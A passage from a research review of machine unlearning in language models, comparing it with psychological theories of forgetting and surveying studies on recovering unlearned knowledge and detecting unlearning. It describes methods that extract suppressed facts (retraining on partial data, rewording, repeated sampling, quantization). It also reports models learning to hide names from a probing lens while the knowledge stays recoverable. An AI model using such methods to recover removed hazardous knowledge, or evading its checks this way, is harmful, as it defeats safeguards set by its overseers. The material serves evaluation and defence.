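The theorem does not guarantee that anyone can recover the information. Suppose training adds a correction **e** for the novelist's birthplace, and unlearning later adds −**e** for the same input. Both terms still appear in the formula, which records how the layer was trained, but the weights store only the sum of all the terms. The two corrections cancel, so the weights are the same as if neither step had happened.

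Experiments on models are more persuasive. Hong and colleagues' restorations suggest that unlearning changes retrieval more than storage, and the same distinction helps explain failures in models that have not undergone unlearning. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when shown the passage that led up to it, and as known only if the model could also answer four differently worded questions, two of them in the reverse direction.

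GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall 25 to 33% when they had to answer without reasoning first. Reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly. The passages might have made some answers easier to guess, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts. As in Tulving and Pearlstone's experiment, a better cue brought out information that a plain question did not.

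Even so, matching outputs are weak evidence of a matching cause. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, proved that an unlearned model and a retrained one can agree on every output in a test and then diverge after a single training step. If the step uses example *i* and changes only the last layer, the output for another example *x* changes by

−η(**φ**(*i*)·**φ**(*x*))**g**,

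where η is the step size, **φ** is the model's internal representation of an example, and **g** is the error signal. Two models with the same outputs have the same **g**. But if one represents the two examples as similar and the other does not, the lesson from *i* will carry over to *x* in only one of them. If two networks can differ this much despite identical outputs, a network and a person certainly can. The same result supports relearning tests, because further training can expose a difference that the outputs conceal.

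### Unlearning as new learning

Unlearning by fine-tuning is a form of training, so the obvious explanation for the forgetting is that new learning interferes with old. This weakens the case for borrowing tests of inhibition from research on human memory.

Psychologists had the same argument about extinction, in which an animal stops responding to a signal that no longer predicts food or a shock. Pavlov and Hull explained it by inhibition, but Guthrie held in 1935 that the animal had merely learned a new response to the signal. The old response can return by itself or after one reminder, which shows that it was not erased but is consistent with both explanations. New learning and inhibition can also work together. Bjork cites his 1985 study with Gelfand, suggesting that forgetting a list on instruction is a by-product of learning new material to replace it.

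New learning can also hide facts without supplying a rival answer to each question. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) taught a small language model the biographies of two groups of invented people, A and B. They then trained it only on new people, whose answers overlapped with group B's. The model's recall of group A collapsed, partly returned as the same training continued, and then slowly declined.

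In a simplified network, Palit and colleagues traced the collapse to structure that all the inputs shared. Learning the new answers shifted the internal states for everyone in the same direction, towards the kind of answer common among the new people. The new answers outweighed those for group A, but the differences between group A's members survived. Once the network had learned the new facts individually, the shared shift became a hindrance, and further training reversed it. Meanwhile, small changes to individual facts built up and caused lasting loss. Subtracting the shared shift eliminated the collapse in the language model too.

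This pattern resembles interference, because new answers appear in place of old ones. It also resembles context change, because all the old memories shift together, and it is close to Postman's idea that learners suppress a whole set of responses. We therefore can't tell which explanation fits just from knowing that fine-tuning is learning.

### What each explanation predicts

The table applies the psychologists' explanations to an unlearned model. Storage loss here means complete loss, so the right comparison is a model that was never trained on the data.

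| Test | Inhibition | Interference | Context change | Storage loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings in relearning | Large | Large | Large | None |
| Return of items not retrained | Yes, if one restraint covers them | Yes, if they share a rival answer | Yes, if retraining restores the old setting | No |
| New cues | Little help | Help, if the rival is not tied to them | Help only if they restore the old setting | No help |
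| Restored context | Little help | Some help, if the rival belongs to the new setting | Most help | No help |
| Internal readability | Answer present until the restraint acts | Answer present beside a stronger rival | Answer may appear only in the old setting | Answer absent |
| Marks left by the forgetting itself | Components that oppose the answer | A preference for the replacement | A shift that affects many prompts | None necessary |

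Savings are evidence against storage loss, but they don't show which of the other explanations is correct. If an untrained model needs 50 steps to learn the novelist's birthplace and the unlearned model needs 5, its savings are 0.9. If the unlearned model had lost the fact from storage, it should also need about 50 steps. A lack of savings is harder to interpret, because a strong restraint or rival could slow relearning even if the fact were still there.

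Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn a hundred facts about the novelist, and someone then retrains it on twenty of them. If the model had learned a single restraint that holds back everything about her, removing it should bring back the other eighty. *SoK* describes evidence that a restraint can be broad, since models trained by gradient ascent to forget material about theft also suppress related material, such as bomb-making. Under interference, the eighty should return if "I don't know" had displaced them all, but not if a separate false answer had displaced each one. Under context change, they should return if the retraining restores the old internal setting. Under storage loss, the model should recover only what it can infer from the twenty.

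Researchers could test new cues by asking a model which novelists came from Trieste instead of where a particular novelist was born. Inhibition of the fact itself should block both questions. Interference should block only the question tied to the rival answer, although in Tomlinson and colleagues' two-stage model a rival can block every cue. If context change is the cause, new wording should help only if it resembles the setting in which the model learned the fact. Lizzo and Heck found that unlearning in English carried over to Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Roman letters, but not to Hindi in its own script. That result is evidence against complete storage loss, but it fits either interference or context change. Researchers should also ask the original model the new question, since some wordings worked poorly even before unlearning.

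Restoring the context could mean returning the passage that surrounded a fact in training, or subtracting a shift in the model's internal activity. The context-change explanation predicts the largest recovery of the fact. A rival answer should weaken if the model learned it only in the new context. Inhibition of the fact itself should persist in either context, but inhibition of a whole learning episode, which psychologists propose for the list method, might lift. The restored passage must not contain the answer or strong clues to it.

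Researchers can probe a model's activations for a fact, which has no close counterpart in the human experiments. If a restraint acts late in the network, a probe should find "Trieste" in earlier layers. Under interference, it should find both "Trieste" and the rival. Context change is harder to detect because the weights may hold a fact that the current prompt never activates. When a probe finds nothing, researchers therefore can't tell whether the context has changed or the fact is gone from the weights. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) restored internal features and concluded that most approximate unlearning methods only suppress information.

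Each kind of block should also leave a different trace in the model. Inhibition requires some component that opposes the answer, interference leaves an unusual preference for the replacement, and context change may alter responses to unrelated prompts. Storage loss need not leave a trace, because a model retrained without the fact lacks only that fact. But a crude attempt to remove knowledge can damage the model noticeably, so such traces do not prove that the knowledge is still there.

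### Predictions that need no psychology

Long before developers began unlearning facts from language models, neural network researchers predicted that forgotten items could return without being retrained themselves. Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, analysed networks that had learned one set of associations and then partly forgotten it while learning another. Retraining on some of the old associations also improved the rest.

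Stone and Jupp (2007) proved in *Free-Lunch Learning* that relearning some associations can improve others even when the forgetting comes from random noise. A network with just two weights can be drawn as a point on a sheet of paper. The weight settings that give the right answer for one association form a line, and those for a second association form another. The trained network sits where the lines cross. Noise moves it away, and relearning one association moves it to the nearest point on that association's line. This also brings it closer to the other line about 68% of the time. As networks get larger, improvement on the other associations becomes nearly certain if the number of associations grows in proportion to the number of weights.

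The size of the improvement depends on spare capacity. In Stone and Jupp's linear networks, relearning removes on average a share of the error on the other associations equal to

number of associations relearned / number of weights.

Relearning 50 of 100 associations in a network with 100 weights removes half of the remaining error. Relearning 90 of 100 in a network with 1,000 weights removes only 9%. This suggests that if a huge language model were damaged at random, relearning part of what it lost should recover little of the rest. But unlearning changes weights in directions that matter for the forget set, not at random, so retraining on part of that set could undo much more.

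If unlearning had completely erased the forget set, retraining a model on some of the items would not make the others return. They could still return if the stored memory were only partly damaged, so their return does not prove that unlearning merely blocked access to an intact memory. *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models* adds that researchers must separate recovery, which depends on the original learning, from generalisation, which does not. A model that never learned the forget set can serve as a control if it gets the same retraining.

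Engineers could also predict savings, or faster relearning, from the fact that unlearning often leaves a model's weights close to their old values. They can check whether answers are still readable inside the model, or whether extra training has left traces, without a theory of human memory. Psychology is more useful for choosing comparisons, such as testing only items that the model has not been shown again, or varying the cue and the setting separately. Without those comparisons, inhibition, interference and context change could explain a model's recovery of its old answers equally well.

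## Does unlearned knowledge come back?

Unlearned models often give their old answers again after some further training, and sometimes after the question is just reworded. If unlearning had removed the knowledge completely, neither step should help an unlearned model more than it helps a model that never had the knowledge. Only some experiments include a never-taught model, and a recovery that looks large on its own can look much smaller when compared with that model's results.

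### Relearning the forget set

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) made Yi-6B, a six-billion-parameter language model, unlearn scientific abstracts and computer code, then briefly retrained it. They call forgetting reversible if retraining restores performance on the forget set, and catastrophic if unlearning also severely reduces performance on the retain set. These distinctions give four regimes, and the table shows the percentage accuracy for an example of each. Before unlearning, the model scored 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

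| Regime | Forget set, unlearned | Retain set, unlearned | Forget set, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, limited damage | 66 to 71 | 53 to 59 | about 77 |
| Reversible, general collapse | 9.1 | 6.2 | 80.0 |
| Irreversible, general collapse | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| Irreversible, limited damage | 37.8 | 55.9 | 46.9 |

Both models collapsed after a hundred successive rounds of gradient ascent. They differed only in the size of their training steps, which were six times as large in the model that never recovered. Anyone testing them before retraining would have found both ruined.

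The rise from 9.1% to 80.0% doesn't prove that the model had kept its knowledge of the abstracts and code. The retraining used the forget set, so the model could have learned some of it again. Much of any text is also predictable from general knowledge of language, as Kim and colleagues' never-taught model showed, so the collapsed model may mainly have regained its ability to read abstracts and code. Xu and colleagues judged recovery against the original model, which cannot separate these possibilities. Comparing the retrained model with a never-taught model given the same retraining would separate them.

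Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, raise the same objection to counting training steps. If an unlearned model recovers a fact in ten steps, we can't tell whether that is fast without knowing how many steps a model needs to learn the fact from scratch.

An experiment in *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (Rupa and Andy, 2026) shows that a small number of training steps can be misleading. The researchers trained a tiny network of about 800,000 parameters on text containing one planted secret, a short code, until it reproduced the secret every time. They then suppressed the secret by editing different parts of the network, and trained the network on the secret again. The secret returned after one, two or three steps, depending on which part they had edited.

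These step counts are weak evidence of large savings, because no never-taught network took the test for comparison. The unedited network, which had always produced the secret, also took two steps, and a network with suppressed knowledge took three, so the measure has little room to show differences. The result does show that none of the edits made the secret hard to restore, which is what matters to someone worried about an attacker who already has the text.

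Rupa and Andy found better evidence that something had survived in a version of the network with nine secrets. They trained it to imitate a second network that had never memorised any fixed secret, until its chance of reciting one fell below 0.01%. A linear probe could still distinguish the memorised prompts from similar ones with 92% accuracy, even for prompts left out of the probe's training. In the second network, the best accuracy was 66%. The first network had copied the second's answers without copying its internal activity. Some trace of the memorised prompts therefore remained, but it may only mark them as familiar and may not contain the secrets.

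#### Savings for a single fact

Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, made the comparison that the other relearning tests lack, although with ordinary forgetting and not with unlearning. Zhou taught a small Qwen model invented facts such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium". Each fact had three possible histories:

- In the learned history, the model read the fact itself.
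- In the control history, it read about Myrorak and about zoridium, but never together.
- In the wrong-answer history, it read that Myrorak's element was queltrium.

Every fact went through all three histories in different training runs, so the facts were equally easy across histories. Zhou then trained all the models on about 3,000 new facts, which made them partly forget the old ones. Finally, Zhou taught each model the true facts again.

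Models that had once learned a fact relearned it faster. Early in relearning, their odds of giving the right answer rose by a factor about 19% larger than in the control history (a difference of 0.177 in log-odds, averaged over 192 facts and three training runs). A fact new to the model took about four updates to learn well, and earlier learning saved roughly 0.7 of an update, or savings of about 0.18 in Ebbinghaus's terms.

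The control history rules out familiarity with the names as the explanation for the savings. The wrong-answer history gave no advantage over the control, so there is no sign that practice at answering questions about Myrorak's element explains them either. Practice could still have contributed, because interference from the wrong answer, "queltrium", may have cancelled out its benefit. The model did seem to learn slightly more slowly after learning "queltrium", but the difference was too small and variable to rely on.

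Some of the link between Myrorak and zoridium had therefore probably survived, which is evidence against complete storage loss. But savings of 0.18 are much smaller than we would expect if the fact were intact and only blocked, so a weakened association fits better. The forgetting was also incomplete, since the models with the learned history still favoured the right answer before relearning began. The savings remained when Zhou adjusted for this head start. No one has yet run the same three-way comparison on unlearned models, where it would be most useful.

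### Facts left out of the retraining

Retraining a model on some forgotten facts and testing it on others avoids the problem of giving away the answers. Deeb and Roger did this with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. They chose facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and made the model unlearn all of them. They then retrained it on 628 of the facts and tested it on the other 157. Their recovery rate is

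(accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining).

The recovery rate for knowledge from pre-training was at least 88% with each of three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. The old answers still came back when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%.

This favours a block that covers many facts at once. The block could be a single restraint, a shared habit of answering badly, or a shift in the model's internal setting. The result counts against interference in which each fact has its own competing answer. Training on wrong answers should produce that kind of interference, yet retraining on some facts brought back the others. The evidence on this method is less decisive than on the other two because wrong answers had lowered accuracy less to begin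 with. Deeb and Roger also unlearned the facts as plain sentences but retrained and tested the model with multiple-choice questions, so the retraining may have restored a setting in which the model had always been able to answer.

For one set of facts, the birth years of people with randomly generated names, the comparison was a model that had never seen any of them. After the retraining, it scored at most 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so learning some of the birth years evidently does not teach a model the others.

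The model had learned the birthdays by fine-tuning. Its recovery rate for them was high after RMU but below 35% after gradient difference and after training on wrong answers. Even 35% would overstate how much knowledge was left. If the original model answered nearly every question correctly, a model that was never taught the birthdays and scored 31.2% would also have a recovery rate of a little over 31%. Gradient difference and training on wrong answers may have removed most of the birthdays, or they may have hidden each one separately.

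Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning adds facts superficially, so that more training easily removes them. In a related finding from another small model, Rupa and Andy's probe recognised passages memorised during pre-training but did no better than chance on a secret added by fine-tuning. Models also learn TOFU's fictitious authors by fine-tuning, so an unlearning method that passes TOFU may fail on knowledge from pre-training.

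Deeb and Roger tried to build a model that hid facts one by one, so that retraining it on some would leave the rest hidden. They taught birthdays to the first half of the model's layers, froze those layers, and trained the second half to suppress some people's birthdays but not others. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell from 98% to 35%. Although the suppression was fairly selective, retraining on some of these birthdays raised accuracy on the rest to 83%, about the same as for the birthdays the model had been trained to keep. Deeb and Roger caution that a method that hid each fact in a different part of the network might still pass their test.

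#### Similar sentences or a similar subject

One possible explanation for such recoveries is that text about a forgotten subject acts as a reminder, but the evidence for this is weaker than it first appeared. In BLUR, an earlier benchmark, retraining on closely related text restored more than retraining on loosely related text. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, point out that BLUR's sets of text differed in size, so models trained on larger sets took more training steps. When they equalised the number of steps and recorded the best score reached during retraining, most of the advantage of closely related text disappeared.

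They then compared retraining on the same subject with retraining on the same sentence form. A Llama model had learned all the TOFU authors and unlearned ten of them. The test question gave an author's birthplace and date of birth and asked for the full name. For an author born in Kuwait City in 1956, for example, the answer is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. They retrained one group of models on other questions about the unlearned authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. They retrained another group on questions that also asked for a full name, but about authors the model had not unlearned.

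To check that the second set was closer in form, Yoon and colleagues scored each pair of texts by

1 − (single-character edits needed to turn one into the other) / (length of the longer one).

The average similarity to the test questions was 0.45 for the questions about other authors and 0.23 for those about the same authors.

After all three unlearning methods, training on questions about other authors restored more names than training on questions about the same authors. After fifty steps of gradient ascent, the questions about other authors brought names back within a few updates, while the questions about the same authors brought back none, even though they contained the missing names. After repeated training on "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City", the model could still fail to name the author born in Kuwait City.

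Unlearning had apparently blocked answers to a type of question, and practice with that type removed the block. Context change explains this well if the form of the question counts as part of the context. Interference from one bad response shared by all questions of that form also explains it well. If unlearning had inhibited each name separately, practising other names should not have lifted the inhibition. The direction of the questions may have contributed, since those about the same authors went from name to birthplace and the test went from birthplace to name. The names are too unusual for guessing to explain their return, but retraining a never-taught model on the same questions would settle whether it could.

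These results bear on the dispute over whether people who see part of a forgotten list again recover only the words they saw, as Basden and colleagues thought, or others too, as Bäuml and Samenieh found. In models, facts left out of the retraining can clearly return. Deeb and Roger retrained on four-fifths of the facts, an even larger share than the two-thirds of a list that Bäuml and Samenieh showed, so we can't tell from their result whether a small reminder is enough. Yoon and colleagues went further, restoring the names with questions about other authors, without showing the model any of the forgotten material. The nearest parallel in the human experiments, though not an exact one, is a return to an earlier frame of mind.

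#### Predicting which models recover

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked in *Measure, Don't Optimize* whether recovery could be predicted before retraining a model. They examined 398 unlearned models released by other researchers, all trained on TOFU. When a model did not say a forgotten name in response to a question, they looked for the name in its internal layers. They used the Jacobian lens, a relative of the logit lens that also estimates how later layers would transform a hidden state. They counted a name as accessible if part of it appeared among the top ten tokens in any layer they examined. They then scaled the results so that a model never taught the names scored 0 and the original model scored 1.

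The median unlearned model scored 0.69. Song and colleagues then retrained a sample of the models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on others. They gave the never-taught model the same retraining and subtracted its gain from the unlearned models' gains, so ordinary learning and lucky guesses cannot explain the recovery they report.

Models with higher scores recovered more of the unlearned knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.35) and needed fewer steps to recover it (−0.70). Higher scores also went with more recovery within each of the eight unlearning methods, so the pattern doesn't just reflect some methods being weaker than others. The correlation with recovery was only 0.18 among models that had passed the usual test of forgetting, where a warning would be most useful.

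The same accessibility scores did not predict which facts would return. Given one fact that came back and one that didn't, the scores ranked the pair correctly between 50% and 56% of the time, where chance is 50%. The best alternative, the probability of the right answer before retraining, was correct 58% of the time. Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning disables a path that many facts share, that retraining on a few authors reopens it, and that which other facts then return depends on the details of the retraining.

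This agrees with Deeb and Roger's result and with Hong and colleagues' finding that restoring a few components brings back most of a model's output. If each fact had its own rival answer or its own degree of damage, we might expect to see differences between the facts beforehand. But failing to predict those differences is weak evidence, because each fact's score rests on very few readings and may be too noisy.

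### Asking in a different way

A new question can reveal stored knowledge without any retraining, much as a category name helps people recall a word. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote questions that reach a forgotten fact through one or more steps of reasoning. For example, if a model has unlearned that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, one can ask on which continent he held citizenship. They used six forms of reasoning, including chains like this one, eliminating alternatives, and rejecting a claim because it implies something false.

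They tested six unlearning methods on three models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. Their measure of forgetting is

1 − (accuracy after unlearning) / (accuracy before unlearning),

which corrects for the fact that some questions were harder from the start. After NPO, the Llama model had lost 72% of its accuracy on direct questions but only 27% on questions that argued from a false consequence. After RMU, the same model had lost 22% on direct questions and 88% on questions that asked for something several facts had in common.

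Indirect questions were therefore not reliably better at bringing knowledge out. Qian and colleagues report 108 comparisons between direct and indirect questions, and the indirect questions showed less forgetting in 62, more in 45, and the same amount in one. Some of these differences may have nothing to do with the forgotten fact, since unlearning can damage a model's reasoning, and some indirect questions may let the model work out the answer from other knowledge. Comparison with a model that was never taught the fact would help here too. The results do show that forgetting depends heavily on the cue. Complete storage loss should have lowered accuracy on every kind of question that needs the fact, but in several cases accuracy hardly fell.

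#### Well-connected facts

To test its prediction that well-connected facts leak most, *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* uses prompts about Harry Potter and about United States senators, with four models of 2.7 to 13 billion parameters. For each subject, a network links the people, places and things that occur together in the source texts. The entanglement score of a prompt is the sum, over everything it names, of

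(number of mentions) × 0.85^(links to the nearest central figure).

Mentioning a central figure adds 1 to the score, and mentioning someone two links away adds about 0.72. Before unlearning, models answered higher-scoring prompts more accurately (correlations between 0.39 and 0.51).

The effect of unlearning depended on the method. One method, first used to unlearn Harry Potter, trains the model to continue prompts about the subject with generic text. It lowered the correlation to between 0.16 and 0.33. The other method, gradient ascent with a penalty for changing answers about other subjects, made the correlation negative in every model and for both subjects, with values between −0.14 and −0.25.

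To test whether the connections themselves made the difference, the researchers rewrote prompts to name more or fewer people and things while asking the same question. The table shows the percentage of factually correct answers before and after rewriting.

| Change to the prompt | Generic text: before | Generic text: after | Gradient ascent: before | Gradient ascent: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
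| More connections | 11 | 69 | 13 | 4 |
| Fewer connections | 74 | 12 | 37 | 62 |

The paper's explanation is that training on generic text only suppresses the knowledge in the model's output, while gradient ascent damages the knowledge itself, and damages well-connected facts most because they share weights with many other facts.

The results for generic text fit interference, since the model gives the bland continuation less often when the prompt offers more cues. Some of the rise from 11% to 69% could come from guessing, because a prompt that names more people also gives more clues. The study has no comparison model trained without text about Harry Potter.

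The explanation for gradient ascent is harder to accept. Removing names from a prompt raised correct answers from 37% to 62%. Shortening a prompt cannot restore a destroyed fact to the weights, so many of those facts must still have been there. It seems more likely that gradient ascent trained the models to fail when they detected the forbidden subject, and that more names made it easier to detect. That would be closer to inhibition triggered by a cue than to loss of the stored fact.

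#### Asking many times

Researchers usually test an unlearned model by taking the most probable token at each step, but chatbots normally pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, therefore asked each question many times and checked whether any of the answers gave the forgotten fact away. If a model has a probability *q* of revealing the fact in one answer, its chance of doing so at least once in *k* independent answers is

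1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*.

With *q* at just 1%, the chance after 128 answers is about 72%.

This test used a one-billion-parameter Llama model and the fictitious authors in the TOFU dataset. The table gives the average percentage chance that at least one answer contained the right information.

| Model | 1 answer | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8 | 88.6 |
| Unlearned with NPO | 20.6 | 74.5 |
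| Never taught the forget set | 16.9 | 62.2 |
| Unlearned with a stronger variant of NPO | 10.9 | 55.2 |
| Unlearned with the researchers' own method | 0.1 | 4.1 |

Given 128 tries, a model that never learned about these authors still gives the right information 62.2% of the time. It can guess that an author born in Kuwait writes in Arabic, or that a book on leadership concerns leadership. Only about 12 points of NPO's 74.5% therefore require memory. By this measure, NPO removed about half of the difference between the original model and the never-taught one.

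Another example from Reisizadeh and colleagues concerns a news story about a Polish bus to Hel, whose operator changed its route number from 666 to 669. The question mentioned the old number. In 64 tries, models that had unlearned the story by three different methods all produced 669 at least once, and so did a model retrained without the story.

At the other extreme, the model that scores only 4.1% does worse than a model that was never taught the material, because it has learned to avoid correct answers that an untaught model would sometimes guess.

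Repeated sampling does little to distinguish between explanations, since any of them can leave the right answer with a small probability. Better evidence comes from Reisizadeh and colleagues, who found that once a model happens to produce the first token of a forgotten answer, it often completes the rest with high confidence. In these cases the block affects how the answer begins and leaves the later words intact, as when someone who cannot recall a name produces it at once from the first letter. This fits either a rival response that is stronger only at the start or a restraint that acts only there.

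### Recovery from compression and unrelated training

The most persuasive recoveries in people come from changes that supply none of the missing material, such as the signal that ends posthypnotic amnesia. A close equivalent for models is quantization, a form of compression that rounds a model's weights to a small set of values. Developers often use it to run models on cheaper hardware. According to Song and colleagues, work by Zhang and colleagues in 2025 showed that this rounding alone can restore much of what a model has unlearned.

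Unlearning methods are designed to preserve a model's other abilities, so they tend to change each weight only slightly. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.412 to 0.418, and quantization then compresses the model by rounding every weight to the nearest tenth. Both values round to 0.4, so the change is lost. If this happens to enough weights, the compressed model is nearly the same as a compressed copy of the original.

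Rounding a model's weights doesn't teach it anything, so the knowledge it recovers must already have been in the weights. That rules out storage loss in these cases. The recovery doesn't favour inhibition, interference or context change over one another, because rounding cancels small changes to the weights whatever their effect. Rounding is more like undoing the instruction to forget than like returning people to an earlier frame of mind.

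Training on unrelated text is closer to a change of setting. In BLUR's tests on Harry Potter, Yoon and colleagues found that retraining on *Lorem ipsum*, the mock Latin used as filler text, brought back about as much as retraining on text about Harry Potter. A model can't learn about Harry Potter from mock Latin, so if the knowledge itself returned, unlearning had left it in place and almost any further training was enough to disturb the block.

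However, the score in this test measured how many words the model's answers shared with the original model's answers. A model that has started to write badly can raise this score just by writing normal sentences again. The exact names in Yoon and colleagues' TOFU experiment are much better evidence that the model recovered facts.

Other unrelated training has restored very little. When Rupa and Andy trained their edited network on ordinary background text for fifty steps, its probability of giving the secret stayed below 0.3%. In the same test, a network with random weights, which had never learned anything, stayed below 1.6%. Background training therefore had no more effect on the edited network than on an untrained one. On its own, this result could reflect either storage loss or a narrow block on the secret that general training doesn't affect.

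Xu and colleagues got a similar result with a variant of gradient difference that changes only the most influential weights. Retraining the unlearned model on material from the retain set raised its accuracy on the forget set only from 37.8% to 46.9%. In another run, retraining on unrelated text raised accuracy from 27.8% to 31.5%. They call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible", and they are right to say "seemingly", because retraining on the forget set is a harder test, and a tenth of that set was enough to restore performance in their main experiments.

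### When knowledge stayed away

A model can fail a recovery test even when it still stores the knowledge. Xu and colleagues tried compression, adversarial prompts and five worked examples from the forget set on models whose general performance had collapsed but could still be recovered. None of these restored performance, but retraining did. If they had stopped after the gentler tests, they would have mistaken recoverable models for ones that had lost everything. Other models stayed at around 2% even after retraining on the forget set, but they had also lost nearly all their other abilities, so they are not good examples of selective forgetting.

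Song and colleagues found more promising cases. They compared models with deep and shallow unlearning, judging depth by a separate method that transplants internal activity to see how much of a fact remains usable. After retraining on some of the forgotten authors, the models with shallow unlearning recovered many facts about the others, 80% with gradient difference and 69.5% with RMU. The models with deep unlearning recovered 2.5% and 0%, respectively.

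The same unlearning method can therefore leave knowledge easy or very hard to recover, depending on its settings. The difficulty was not a result of general damage to the model, since the deeply unlearned gradient-difference models scored 0.56 on a test of general usefulness and the shallow ones scored 0.44. The deeply unlearned models come closest to what storage loss predicts. A block that lifts when a model relearns related facts cannot explain their results, though a separate block on each fact still could.

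Song and colleagues also tried to produce deep unlearning by training models to lower their accessibility scores directly. The scores fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of facts that returned after retraining rose from 28% to 39%. The models had learned to keep the names out of the places where the lens was applied. The few cases in which knowledge did not return all come from TOFU, whose fictional authors the models had learned about through fine-tuning. Similarly, the birthdays in Deeb and Roger's study resisted recovery, while facts from pre-training came back.

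## Can unlearning be detected?

Detecting unlearning can mean finding out whether a language model has been through it, what the developer made the model forget, or whether the model still contains that material. These questions need different tests. Gu, Huang and colleagues warn in *From Evasion to Concealment* that stock refusals and nonsense answers can look like deliberate suppression. If a model refuses every question about one novelist, we can guess that its developer intervened on that subject, but we can't tell whether the model holds any facts about her.

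### Hiding a memory from a brain-wave test

Psychologists have a similar problem when they test people for guilty knowledge. One test relies on the P300, a brain wave that grows when a person sees something she recognises as meaningful. If a thief stole a watch, the word *watch* should produce a larger P300 in the thief than in an innocent suspect. The test assumes that the thief can't help recognising the word.

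To check that assumption, Bergström, Anderson and colleagues (2013), in *Intentional retrieval suppression can conceal guilty knowledge in ERP memory detection tests*, had 24 people in Magdeburg and 24 in Cambridge imagine burgling houses on a computer, where they found 24 objects. The participants then read words while electrodes recorded their brain waves. They pressed one button for a few target words they had memorised and another for everything else, including the names of stolen objects. Everyone took the test under three conditions:

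- In the innocent condition, none of the words referred to the burglary.
- In the cooperative condition, participants tried to remember the burglary whenever they saw a reminder.
- In the uncooperative condition, they tried to keep the burglary out of mind.

When participants cooperated, words naming the stolen objects produced a larger P300 than unrelated words did. Suppression removed this difference in Magdeburg, where the three kinds of word were equally common, but only reduced it in Cambridge, where just one word in six named a stolen object. Averaged over both experiments and several ways of scoring, the test classed 22% more participants as guilty when they cooperated than when they suppressed.

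After the test, participants recalled the suppressed objects no worse than objects that had not come up in it, and if anything slightly better, so they had hidden the memories from the test without forgetting them.

Suppression may also leave its own mark. *Suppressing Unwanted Autobiographical Memories Reduces Their Automatic Influences* (2015) reports the experiment in which people stole a ring and then suppressed the memory, and the P300 shrank again. But *Suppressing Unwanted Memories Reduces Their Unintended Influences* (Hu, Bergström and colleagues, 2017) reports that a negative wave following the P300 grew larger, and that a measure combining the two waves accurately identified the people who had suppressed the memory.

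The burglary experiments do not support this as a general method. Bergström and colleagues used a similar combined measure, but in Cambridge it was still less accurate when participants suppressed their memories. In Magdeburg it worked poorly even when participants cooperated. A search across the whole scalp found no other sign of guilt. The difference might be due to the ring thieves having acted out a real theft, but many other details might also explain it.

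### Recognising an unlearned model

An unlearning trace is a measurable sign, in a model's outputs or internal activity, that the model has been through unlearning. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, looked for such traces in answers unrelated to the forgotten material. They compared four models of 7 to 34 billion parameters with versions that had unlearned hazardous knowledge through RMU, which scrambles internal activity, or NPO, which makes the unwanted answers less likely. They put the same questions to both versions and trained small classifiers to tell which version had produced each answer, using either the text or the model's activity just before it generated each token.

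NPO was easy to detect. For Zephyr, the smallest model, the text classifier was right 99 to 100% of the time, even on unrelated questions, probably because NPO had made the model's answers worse in general. RMU was harder to detect from text. The table gives the percentage of answers that text classifiers assigned to the right version of the model after RMU, as reported in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*.

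| Model | Questions used to train the classifier | Hazardous knowledge | General knowledge | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | Hazardous and general | 93 | 79 | 68 |
| Llama, 8 billion | Hazardous only | 95 | 52 | 55 |
| Yi, 34 billion | Hazardous and general | 94 | 96 | 87 |

The classifier trained only on hazardous questions was about as accurate on other subjects as guessing, which would be right half the time. Even with mixed training, the text classifier scored only 54% for Zephyr on general knowledge. Classifiers that used internal activity were generally more than 90% accurate on unrelated questions.

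Chen, Pal and colleagues conclude that unlearning is easier to detect in larger models. The evidence is weak, because the four models come from different families. Wizwand's *RMU Unlearning Detection on MMLU (test)*, a web page that collects published results, lists a detection score of 77% for a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, slightly below the score for the smaller Llama.

To see what the classifiers might be using, the researchers found the direction in which a model's internal activity varied most and compared the two versions along it. After NPO, the activity had clearly shifted in the final layer. After RMU, it had shifted in the earlier layers that RMU had changed, even when the model was answering harmless questions, but not in the final layer. Another analysis, which allowed for curved patterns, did separate the two versions in the final layer. But that analysis used labels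 showing which version each answer came from, so the classifiers' accuracy on new questions is better evidence of a real difference.

Detection is less reliable on a model the classifier wasn't trained on. Wizwand's *RMU Unlearning Detection on Llama-3.1-8B (test)* lists a best accuracy of 99.6%, but only 75 to 82% for classifiers trained on other models. An investigator would often face this harder task, since anyone who already has labelled copies of a model from before and after unlearning doesn't need a detector.

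The comparison also doesn't show whether the classifier detects unlearning itself or just extra training, since the unlearned model has been trained more than the original. The classifier might give the same result for a model fine-tuned on medical reports. To identify unlearning specifically, it would have to distinguish unlearned models from models with an equal amount of other training.

#### When most models are innocent

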